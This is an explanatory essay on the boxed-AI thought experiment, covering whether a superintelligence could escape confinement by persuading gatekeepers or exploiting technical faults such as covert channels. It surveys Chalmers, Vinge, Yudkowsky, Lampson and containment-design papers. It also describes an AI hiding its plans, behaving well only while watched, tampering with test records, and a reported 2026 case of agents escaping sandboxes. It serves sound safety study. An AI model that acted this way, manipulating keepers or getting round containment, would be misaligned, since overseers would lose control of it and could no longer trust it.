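# How a confined superintelligence might get out: the boxed-AI thought experiment

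## The boxed AI and the terms of the thought experiment

The boxed AI is a thought experiment about whether people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. In it, researchers have built such a machine but do not know whether it is safe. They run it on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room, and communicate with it only by typing questions and reading its answers on a screen. One of them can connect the machine to the outside world, but has promised not to until everyone is satisfied that it is safe. Could the machine still get out, either by influencing the people who guard it or through a fault in the technology that holds it?

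Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, presented the proposal in a short dialogue in 2002. One speaker asks why the builders of an AI should not keep it in "sealed hardware", with a single communication line to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other answers that an AI smarter than a human would just convince them to let it out. Much of the later argument is about whether that answer is right. The rest is about a possibility not mentioned in the dialogue, that the hardware may be less sealed than its owners believe.

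No superintelligence exists, so nobody has been able to run this experiment. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expected any prudent team that built an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) to test it heavily before using it. Such testing needs an environment to run in. Developers already routinely run and test today's weaker AI systems in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In 2026, AI agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet.

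### The terms

*Superintelligence* means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, including understanding people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in the late 1990s, included social skills in the definition alongside scientific creativity and general wisdom. By this definition, the AI in the box is a better judge of character and a better talker than whoever is guarding it.

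In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human being, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Only AI++ counts as superintelligence. Chalmers acknowledges two simplifications. He assumes that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system, and he counts only what a system does, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. The second simplification seems harmless here. The first is easier to doubt, since a machine might be as far beyond us in mathematics as we are beyond mice and still be a mediocre judge of the person guarding it.

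The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a qualitatively better mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only the faster kind of mind.

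The *box* is a sealed setting meant to stop an AI from affecting the world except through channels its keepers allow. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a cage that blocks radio signals, surrounded by high explosives that a gatekeeper is ready to set off, and buried in a concrete bunker. Chalmers imagines a simulated world inside a computer, where the AI can do as it likes while its makers watch. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an *oracle* as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Most versions of the thought experiment are about a boxed oracle, whether or not they use the word.

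A *channel* is any path, intended or not, by which information passes between the box and the outside. An intended channel can be wide, like open conversation, or very narrow, like that of an oracle Armstrong considers, which can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The *gatekeeper* is the person or group that can let the AI out.

*Escape* means gaining effects or access outside the box that the keepers did not intend to allow when they set up the box. The AI may persuade the keepers to grant these or may take them without permission. An AI can escape without leaving its own machine, for example by having a keeper run secret errands for it. Helping to cure a disease does not count as escape if the keepers asked the AI, acting as an oracle, to help.

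Escapes fall into two kinds. In the *human route*, the AI exploits people's beliefs, feelings or mistakes, for example by persuading a guard to let it out. In the *technical route*, it exploits a fault in software, hardware or configuration that the builders missed, without having to persuade anyone. People who design real containers make a similar distinction. In their guidelines for sandbox software, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) say a container should guard against information leakage, social engineering (gaining access by manipulating people) and cyberattacks from within.

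The distinction between technical and human routes is not always clear, because people build the box and most technical faults come from somebody's mistake. The difference lies in what the AI acts on. Exploiting a setting that an engineer has already got wrong is a technical route, while leading the engineer to get it wrong is a human one. Some escapes need both. Armstrong worries about keepers who gladly accept brilliant technology from the oracle but cannot detect the trap inside it.

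### Where the idea came from

Two older lines of thought meet in the boxed AI, one about machines that surpass us and the other about programs that leak.

The machine in the thought experiment comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He was in favour of building the first such machine, and even thought that human survival depended on building it early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make,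 provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this sentence with its proviso, while Chalmers stops just before the proviso. The thought experiment starts from the proviso, and is about what the builders should do if they cannot count on the machine being docile.

The other line comes from computer security and at first had nothing to do with intelligent machines. Butler Lampson, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was working on a problem about ordinary programs. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data. He can already stop the program from reading anything it shouldn't, but he cannot easily stop it from passing on the data he gives it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) defined the *confinement problem* as the problem of running a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except the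 customer who called it. He pointed out that a leak is harder to detect than bad work, because a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted the ways a program might leak information into three categories. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to have. His example is the bill, which has to reach the program's owner and could carry a hidden message in its figures. A strict format limits the message to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can vary how hard it works the computer, which affects the whole system's performance in a way that another program can observe. The signal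 is noisy and may be very slow, but according to information theory, a suitable code will get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

Lampson then looked for rules that would close the leaks. Total isolation, under which the confined program may call no other program, would be sufficient, but he called it "quite impractical" because a program can hardly run without the operating system's services, and those services can themselves carry a signal. He therefore allowed the confined program to call other programs if they too are confined or if the customer trusts them. The customer must also be able to dictate everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this even if it slows the program down. Where the slowdown would be too great, the customer can settle for a limit on how fast the covert channels leak. Lampson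 thought all this feasible in principle. But the method depends on finding every channel, and he thought a rigorous way of doing that was unlikely to exist for a system of even moderate complexity.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied the confinement problem to AI and formally defined it for that setting. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, stresses that confinement was a challenge in computer security long before anyone applied it to superintelligence. He also classes a boxed AI's text terminal as one of Lampson's legitimate channels.

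Lampson's problem fits the boxed AI well but not perfectly. His leaky program has an accomplice outside, its owner, who is waiting for the data and knows how to read them, whereas a boxed AI has nobody outside to begin with. Lampson also did not have to worry about what the program told its customer, since the customer was the one party allowed to hear from it. In the thought experiment the keepers are in the customer's position, and the human route runs through the answers they asked for. A perfect solution to Lampson's problem would therefore close off much of the technical route but leave the human one open.

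The proposal to put Good's machine into something like Lampson's confinement goes back at least to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler in the 1980s. According to Vinge, Drexler argued that rules or physical confinement could hold superhuman devices so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and did not believe it would work. Yudkowsky followed his 2002 dialogue with a game in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. In 2010, Chalmers gave the idea its philosophical form as a "leakproof singularity", in which superhuman AI develops inside a virtual world that lets nothing out.

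People are still making such proposals. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) would keep many different superintelligences in separate boxes. It assumes that somebody can build them, leaves the physical design of the boxes to others, and concedes that keeping more of them raises the risk that at least one escapes.

### What the scenario assumes

A story in which the AI gets out needs six things to be true.

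1. The AI is superintelligent. For the human route what counts is its skill with people, and for the technical route its skill with machines. Even the sceptical speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue allows that a box might work for an AI less intelligent than a human being.

2. It wants something outside the box. "Wants" need not imply any feeling. It means that the AI chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to, and that some of those outcomes lie beyond the box. The usual support for this is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as freedom of action and resources. Chalmers and Armstrong both say that the AI would get out *if* it wanted to.

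3. It knows or infers its situation: that it is in a box, and that there are people outside who could be of use to it. Chalmers thought that access to human texts would be enough for a superintelligence to model much of our psychology. He also thought that it might notice signs of design in its surroundings which its makers believed they had removed.

4. It has at least one channel. This is the hardest assumption to deny, because a box with no channel at all would be useless to the people who built it. Chalmers observes that even watching a simulated world, without ever speaking to anything in it, lets information out.

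5. Someone or something can open the box. On the human route this is a gatekeeper who is able to say yes. Chalmers expects the builders to keep that option for themselves, since many of the benefits of such an AI may lie in giving it more access. On the technical route it is a fault that the AI can both find and reach.

6. Its keepers cannot see what it intends. If they could read its plans as it formed them, they could refuse its requests or shut it down in time. Yudkowsky supposes that a sufficiently advanced AI could manipulate even the appearance of its own thoughts.

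Much depends on how many of the other assumptions follow from assumption 1. A sufficiently intelligent machine might well work out where it is (3), hide its plans (6) and find a fault that everyone else had missed (5), though it could not exploit a fault that did not exist. Intelligence does much less to support assumption 2, that the machine wants to leave. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that a system of any intelligence can have any values. If that is right, the wish to leave needs a separate argument. On the rival view, which he takes from Immanuel Kant, a fully rational being would also be moral, so a superintelligence might not want to harm its keepers.

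Vinge, Chalmers and Yudkowsky hold that no box would contain a superintelligence that wanted to leave, because any channel that makes it useful also gives it a way to influence the people outside. *The AGI Containment Problem* treats escape as the worst case when designing and checking a container for testing AGI, whatever the real system turns out to want. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the scenario assumes too much, since superintelligence does not by itself give a system a flaw to exploit, the information and means to exploit it, or enough time before the defenders respond.

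## The view that no box would hold a superintelligence

Vinge, Chalmers, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Yampolskiy all think that no box would hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, though not all for the same reasons. Vinge argues from speed, Chalmers from what makes an AI useful to us, and Yampolskiy from the general record of security systems. Chalmers, Bostrom and Yampolskiy still see some use for a box in the early stages, before the AI inside is far more intelligent than we are.

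### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers gave the most explicit version in 2010. He does not number his steps, but they amount to this:

1. An AI that is useful or interesting to us must have some effect on us. At the very least, we must be able to observe it.
2. Observing it lets information out of the box, and that information affects the people who receive it.
3. People control the exit, and they have reasons to open it.
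4. A superintelligence that understands human psychology can work out what would lead those people to open the exit.
5. So if a superintelligence wants to leave, it almost certainly will.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support his remark that a leakproof box is "impossible, or at least pointless". If anything comes out of the box, it is not leakproof, and if nothing does, the builders can learn nothing from the machine. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) reports a similar argument from Bostrom, that even minimal communication channels cannot fully guarantee safety, while complete isolation would mean giving up the enormous benefits people wanted from the machine.

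However, information can leak out without the AI escaping. We could receive information about how it plays chess for years, for example, without giving it access to anything. The argument needs premises 3 and 4 to show that a leak would lead to an escape, and premise 4 is the more doubtful of the two.

Chalmers defends premise 4 through a series of cases in which the AI has less and less information about us. If it can talk to us and wants to leave, he says flatly that it will. If it cannot talk to us but has read human texts, he is just as confident that it could behave, under observation, in ways that would lead us to let it out. If it has no texts either, it could still learn something about its designers from the design of its world, and he says only that a superintelligence might find an exit strategy. He is equally cautious about the last case, in which it finds no hints and acts on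 the mere possibility that somebody designed its world.

His conclusion then returns to "almost certainly", which is stronger than the last two cases support. This hardly matters for an oracle, which talks to its keepers and so falls under the first case. It matters more for the box Chalmers recommends, which keeps information about us from getting in. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* reports that Bostrom considers withholding information an unreliable check, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little evidence or even none.

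### Raising an AI in a simulated world

Chalmers thought the box worth building anyway. In a talk described in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he considered four ways of making machines steadily more intelligent (direct programming, brain emulation, learning and simulated evolution). He favoured evolution inside a virtual world, which he called both the most plausible route to superintelligence and the safest. In the 2010 paper he was more cautious about its safety. He wrote that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world "may be hopeless", but that the prospects are better with AI and AI+, the two levels below it, and that the method is almost certainly safer than giving an early AI a body in our world.

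In outline, the builders create the AI inside a simulated environment whose laws allow no action within it to reach the outside. Chalmers calls this rule "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulation. The builders do not communicate with the AI and give it as little information about themselves as they can. They watch how it behaves and processes information in many environments. If they dislike what they find, they leave it in isolation or slow down the computer that runs it. (Chalmers thinks switching it off may be out of the question, since destroying a world of conscious systems would be a form of genocide.) If they like what they find, they remove the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication and only later allowing the AI to act in our world and change its own code.

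Simulating a whole physical world, brains included, would take an enormous amount of computing. Chalmers therefore considers an arrangement that needs less, with a simple simulated physics and the minds running as separate processes. The inhabitants would find no brains in their world, and he expects they would become Cartesian dualists, believing that mind and body are different kinds of thing. They would also find it harder to improve their own minds. Chalmers considers this little loss, because it would give the builders time to examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

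Under these restrictions, nobody can use the AI for much while it stays inside, since a machine that knows nothing about us cannot answer our questions about cancer. The proposal is a way to inspect an AI before release, but premise 4 limits how far anyone can trust the inspection, because a superintelligence that suspected it was being watched could behave well just for its observers. Another difficulty, which Chalmers could not have been expected to foresee in 2010, is that today's large language models learn from an immense body of human writing. A superintelligence descended from them would break his rule about information before anyone had built the box.

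### Vinge's argument from speed

Vinge's argument assumes less than Chalmers's, because the prisoner needs only more time than his masters, not more wisdom. Replying in 1993 to Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines, Vinge asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own houses, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free.

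At a million times human speed, the AI gets about 1.9 years of thought for each minute of the keeper's time. A keeper who takes thirty seconds to write a reply gives the AI almost a year to prepare for the next one. An hour's conversation lasts about 114 years for the AI. Vinge guessed that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought.

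These figures are a little misleading because the extra speed gives the AI more time to think but no more evidence. If the keeper types sixty messages in that hour, the AI has had 114 years to think but has still seen only sixty messages. It must have learned anything else about this keeper beforehand or worked it out. It can test an approach only as fast as the keeper responds. So the argument is strongest where the AI can infer a lot from very little evidence, as Bostrom expects a superintelligence to do.

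The keepers can also simply slow the machine down, a countermeasure Chalmers mentions for other reasons. At human speed, Vinge's prisoner loses his whole advantage. A qualitatively better mind would lose much less, and Vinge thought this kind, his "strong superhumanity", was the better model for guesses about the future. But a millionfold slowdown would stretch one minute's work over nearly two years. Vinge argued that rules built into a superhuman mind, if strict enough to make it safe, would also leave it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous machines. A keeper who slows the machine has the same problem.

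### The people around the box

Competition is also one of the reasons Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom give, in their 2012 paper on oracles, for calling the human part of such a project its weakest point. People make mistakes, even in routines they know well. Ambitious members of the project have a reason to break the rules, because a powerful oracle offers an advantage to anyone who can use it. A team that fears a rival has a reason to drop precautions that slow it down. The AI may also be able to manipulate the people who deal with it.

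Only manipulation requires the AI to be clever. The other three weaknesses would also exist if the box held a dangerous virus, and laboratories already have to manage them. They make the AI's task easier, because an AI that waits for a careless or ambitious keeper may not have to persuade anyone of anything difficult. Better procedures can reduce all these weaknesses, but they depend on people following them.

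Even perfect gatekeepers would not be enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which breaks the risk down into separate events, lists persuading or tricking gatekeepers alongside affecting the outside world in ways the designers failed to anticipate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes a similar premise to Yudkowsky in its reconstruction of his position, that security systems have both human and machine holes which a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit. Hardening the staff does nothing to secure the machine, or vice versa.

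Bostrom therefore argues that any controls must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be impossible to constrain, according to a summary from the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. He divides these controls into those that limit what the AI can do, including boxes, and those that shape what it wants. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as granting that limits could be useful in the initial stages of development. But he did not expect to keep the genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time", because it might find ways to trick its gatekeepers. On this view, builders can use a box while they work on the AI's motives, but they should not count on it holding for long.

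Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, went further and reported a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain such confinement. He cited Vinge, Chalmers and Yudkowsky in support, and thought Yudkowsky's role-plays had done the most to discredit the idea of confinement. This is a thin basis for a consensus, because the writers knew of one another's arguments (Chalmers cites both of the others) and none of them had a superintelligence to test. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

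Yampolskiy's later argument is broader. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, that every security system eventually fails, and adds that if yours has not failed you should "just wait longer". No observation could refute this thesis. It also leaves out how long the wait is, which a keeper needs to know. A box that fails after a thousand years is good enough for a five-year project. Yampolskiy seems to accept something like this, since he described the confinement protocol he proposed in 2011 as one that "might delay" the harm.

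### How small chances add up

A version of the "wait longer" argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that each conversation with the AI carries a 0.1% chance that the keeper releases it. If *p* is the chance of release in one conversation and *n* is the number of conversations, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance passes one half at the 693rd conversation. To keep the total below 1% over a thousand conversations, the keepers would need to reduce the chance in each to about one in 100,000. The 0.1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the chance per conversation for a superintelligence.

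The formula assumes that the chance stays the same and that the conversations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the outcome of another. Neither assumption is very plausible for a series of conversations between the same two parties. The total depends heavily on what replaces them:

| What happens to the 0.1% chance | Total over 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
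| It stays the same, and the conversations are independent | 63% |
| It doubles every 100 conversations, as the AI learns about its keepers | almost 100% |
| It halves every 100 conversations, as the keepers learn about the AI | 18% |
| One fixed fact, such as whether this keeper can ever be persuaded, decides every conversation | 0.1% |

The 0.1% in the last row expresses our ignorance about the keeper. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the keeper can be persuaded, in which case the first conversation succeeds, and otherwise no number of conversations will. In the second row, the AI's total chance of success reaches 50% after only 300 conversations.

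Repetition by itself does not guarantee an escape, but a long run of safe conversations is less reassuring than it seems. If each conversation carries an independent 0.1% chance of escape, a keeper has a 90% chance of getting through the first hundred without one. The same arithmetic applies to several boxes at once, as in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*. With twenty independent boxes, each with a 1% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape is 18%. If the boxes share a design, they may also share its faults, and then the chances are not independent.

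### From "we cannot think of a way out" to "there may be one"

These writers argue that a superintelligence could find a way out that we had missed, because its mind would be far better than ours. None of them can say which route it would take, but they argue that this should not reassure us.

Yudkowsky, in remarks that Yampolskiy quotes, says "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". A keeper who calls escape impossible usually means the second. Yudkowsky also discussed the claim that nobody could ever build a friendly AI, and pointed out that it covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. The same is true of the claim "There is no way out of this box". There may therefore be a way out even if we cannot think of one.

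The claim that no box would hold a superintelligence covers every box that anyone could ever build, so a single box that held would refute it. Chalmers comes close to proving that a useful box must leak something, but his judgment about whether the leak must lead to an escape rests on what he can and cannot foresee.

The more thoroughly we can search for ways out of a box, the more weight our failure to find one deserves. In noughts and crosses, people have checked every possible game and know that a careful player never has to lose, so no amount of intelligence will beat one. Nobody has similarly checked every way an AI might escape from a computer with human guards. If skilled attackers have tried for years to open a lock and failed, that is some evidence that the lock is good, but it is mainly evidence about what attackers of their ability can do, and a superintelligence would by definition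 be more capable.

Yampolskiy tries to make the point more rigorous with a short proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. Even if we accept this proof, it covers only the AI's decisions, and we may still be able to rule out some outcomes. A beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but knows that a grandmaster with only a king left cannot deliver checkmate, because the rules of chess make it impossible whatever the grandmaster plays. A box would be secure in the same way if its builders could show that nothing the AI was able to do would let it out. This is very hard to show when people control the exit, because we have no comparable rules for what a person can come to believe.

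The possibility that there may be a way out is already a serious objection to relying on the box alone, because an escape might be impossible to reverse. Chalmers's stronger "almost certainly" requires a further premise, which *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* calls the Universal Exploitability Premise. It holds that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. If that is true, containment is ultimately futile and safety depends on what the AI wants. The arguments in this section make the premise fairly believable for a complicated box with ordinary people around it, but they support it much less for a simple box that lets out a few bits and then shuts down.

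## The view that escape scenarios are worst-case tests of containment

Some writers use the boxed AI as a worst-case test of containment. They imagine the most capable adversary they can, then ask which safeguards would still hold and which work only if the adversary is stupid, friendly or unlucky. They do not predict that a superintelligence will exist or get out, or conclude that boxes are useless.

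In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) accept the thesis of instrumental convergence and think an advanced AI would probably seek resources and try to protect itself. Even if the thesis is false, they write, it may still serve as "a sort of upper bound on the difficulty of the problem". A container that could hold an AI determined to escape could also hold one that doesn't try. Designers can therefore start work before settling whether anyone will build a superintelligence, or what it would want.

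### Why engineers assume an adversary

Suppose one in a million of the actions open to a system would be disastrous. A system that picks actions at random will hit a disastrous one about once in a million tries, but that rarity is no reason to feel safe if the system is good at searching for such actions and is doing so. For this reason *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on an online forum, rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because few of an AI's possible actions are very bad. In its example, ten smart people check the actions proposed by an AI that is working against them, and the AI probably finds something harmful that all ten miss.

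*The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses an analogy with Quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists that is fast on most lists and very slow on a few. For a million items, a simple version makes about 25 million comparisons on average and about 500 billion at worst. Programmers accept this because the slow cases rarely occur by chance, but an opponent who chose the list could cause the worst case every time. *The Alignment Trap* argues that a highly capable AI with goals opposed to ours would be such an opponent, and that greater capability would make it better at finding rare failures.

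Work on much weaker systems supports the general point. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a study in which researchers trained an AI while choosing disturbances to disrupt it. They found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced.

Engineers also have a reason to assume the worst, whether or not it is likely. Cryptographers design their systems as though somebody reads every message. The cryptographer in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* agrees that usually nobody is listening, but a method that works under the pessimistic assumption also works in easier cases, while a method designed for easy cases may fail in hard ones. A reader's comment on that piece adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than realistic ones.

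According to the post, people confuse different reasons for assuming the worst, and this confusion matters for the boxed AI. Training does not aim to produce a dangerous AI, so the risk at that stage depends on how common dangerous results are. But an AI that wants to leave will search for a weak spot in the box, and a single one may be enough. Worst-case reasoning therefore suits questions about the strength of the box better than questions about what the AI will want.

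In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. People who do this do only half of a cost-benefit analysis, and they demand that anyone who proposes something prove the worst outcome impossible. They can also defend either side of any question. For example, a nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power. Similarly, someone could argue that an AI left unbuilt would have prevented a catastrophe.

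His criticism applies mainly to people who mistake the test for a forecast. It also has some force against the test itself, because strong containment hinders developers. *The AGI Containment Problem* notes that restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would make it much less useful and much harder to study. Babcock and colleagues expect a team that took such measures during a race to fall behind. They therefore distinguish light, medium and heavy containment by how much each hinders developers, and doubt that light measures would hold a superintelligence. A team with a weak system can reasonably choose not to use the heaviest measures.

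### Arguing without a method

The thought experiment does not specify how the AI gets out, and it may not need to, since engineers often build safeguards without knowing what will go wrong. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, point to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost, and to pressure relief valves, which open at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

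Moon and Varshney reason about AI agents in the same way. They suppose the AI may choose any action its software interface offers, at any moment and for any reason, and require the surrounding software to block every forbidden effect. They assume nothing about the AI's intelligence or goals, since a more intelligent AI would still have to choose from the same actions.

The same reasoning applies to the safeguards around a boxed superintelligence. Suppose the keepers instruct the AI never to discuss its release and agree that no keeper may release it alone. The instruction works only if the AI obeys it, whereas the agreement holds no matter what the AI tells any one keeper. The agreement could still fail if the AI persuaded several of them. We can see this difference without predicting what the AI would say.

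Moon and Varshney's guarantee covers only effects that pass through the interface they modelled. It does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware, or whether what the AI says is true. Like a solution to Lampson's confinement problem, it also does not rule out the AI getting out by influencing a person, because software can check that a message is of a permitted kind but cannot determine what it will lead its reader to do.

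### Containment as a way to study early systems

*The AGI Containment Problem* aims to let researchers test AI systems they do not yet fully understand and trust the results, a more modest goal than confining a superintelligence permanently. The paper suggests that the first system with human-level general intelligence might arise unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, and might therefore run without suitable precautions. Tests would show how capable and dangerous the system was, but nobody would know whether the tests were safe until someone had run them. A container should therefore hold even if the AI inside proves much more intelligent than anyone expected.

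In their main example, an AI's makers train it only to get a high score in a video game. It has no hostile purpose. It treats programming errors in the game as part of its world, just as we treat electricity as part of ours, and it might come to treat the computer running the game the same way.

The container also has to stop the AI from tampering with the tests. An AI that knows researchers are testing it will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property they are testing for, so it must not be able to alter the records of its behaviour. Cutting the network connection does not prevent this, so a box that keeps an AI from escaping could still be useless for finding out what the AI is like.

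Babcock and colleagues agree with the sceptics that containment is "not a long-term solution". They want it as a tool for developing AI with more durable safety properties. One is value learning, in which the AI learns what people value and acts on it. Another is corrigibility, in which the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist their efforts. An AI with both properties would not need a box, but developers are very unlikely to get both right at the first attempt.

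Babcock and colleagues also see one advantage in guarding against human error. Most research on such error in security concerns laypeople, or staff spread across a large company. Very few people need direct contact with an AI under test, so a project can choose them carefully and train them. This partly answers Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who called people the weakest point of such a project. But those few people might face extremely clever trickery, and nobody has experience of training anyone to resist a superhuman persuader. Babcock and colleagues also mention stress, spies, and employees who might free the AI out of conviction. The advantage disappears once a company offers the system to the public.

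### Escape as one event among several

A fault tree is a diagram of how a disaster could happen. Analysts start with the disaster and work backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it, marking whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry and identifies the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as its first large-scale use.

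Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this path.
2. Somebody builds an AI that can start down it.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
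5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Preventing any one of the six prevents this kind of catastrophe. Escape comes lower in the tree, as one way for containment to fail. Containment also fails if nobody tries to contain the superintelligence, however good the available boxes are. Barrett and Baum count containment as failed only when the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. An AI that gets one unauthorised message out has escaped its box but is still far from having such an advantage.

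They assign no probabilities because many of the quantities are too uncertain. They concede that their model, like all models, is wrong, but think it can still show what the risk depends on.

An example with invented numbers shows how even an imperfect box can lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that an AI has unsafe goals with probability 0.3 and escapes with probability 0.5, and that a catastrophe happens exactly when both are true. If the two events are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A better box that halves the chance of escape, to 0.25, also halves the chance of catastrophe, to 0.075.

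Now suppose the two events share a cause, such as haste. Half of all projects are in a hurry, and in these the chance of unsafe goals is 0.5 and the chance of escape is 0.8. In the careful half, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, but the chance of catastrophe is now

½ × (0.5 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.21

The chance of catastrophe has risen because the failures tend to occur in the same projects. The benefit of a better box now also depends on who uses it. The chance of catastrophe falls from 0.21 to 0.105 if every project halves its chance of escape, but only to 0.205 if just the careful projects do. The table adds the extreme case, in which the two events overlap as much as they can.

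| Relation between unsafe goals and escape | Catastrophe if escape is 0.5 | Catastrophe if escape is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Haste makes both more likely, and all projects improve | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0.30 | 0.25 |

There is also a more direct reason to doubt that the events are independent. An AI with unsafe goals may have more reason to leave than one with safe goals, so the calculation should use the chance of escape for that kind of AI:

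P(catastrophe) = P(unsafe goals) × P(escape, given unsafe goals)

The boxed-AI thought experiment is about whether a confined AI could get out if it wanted to. Because it assumes the AI wants to get out, it gives no information about how often an AI would want to.

A stronger box might make unsafe goals more likely. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that an AI cut off from people has less opportunity to learn what they value. In the invented example, a box that halved the chance of escape but doubled the chance of unsafe goals would leave the chance of both at 0.15 (0.6 × 0.25). Baum and colleagues suggest that giving the boxed AI a good collection of human decisions and moral reflection might avoid the problem. But Babcock and colleagues warn that information about what people value could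 also help an AI manipulate them.

Baum and colleagues also put numbers into the fault tree, to compare Bostrom's arguments with those of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is more optimistic about the goals an AI would have. They set three of the six conditions to certain and estimated the others from what each man had written:

| Condition | From Bostrom's arguments | From Goertzel's arguments |
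|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 |

They weighted the two sides by their own judgment and arrived at about 0.25. They warn that they put little effort into the estimates, that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that 0.25 is probably too high. Almost all of the fivefold difference between the columns comes from the goals, and very little from containment. But the containment row covers only whether people could recognise an AI's bad values early enough, so the small gap there may understate how much the two men disagree.

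### When safeguards fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the problem of shared causes further. Suppose a project has ten safeguards, each with a one in ten chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing.

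Safety researchers often picture safeguards as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a version in which the holes move over time until they line up, but a capable adversary would not have to wait for that to happen by chance.

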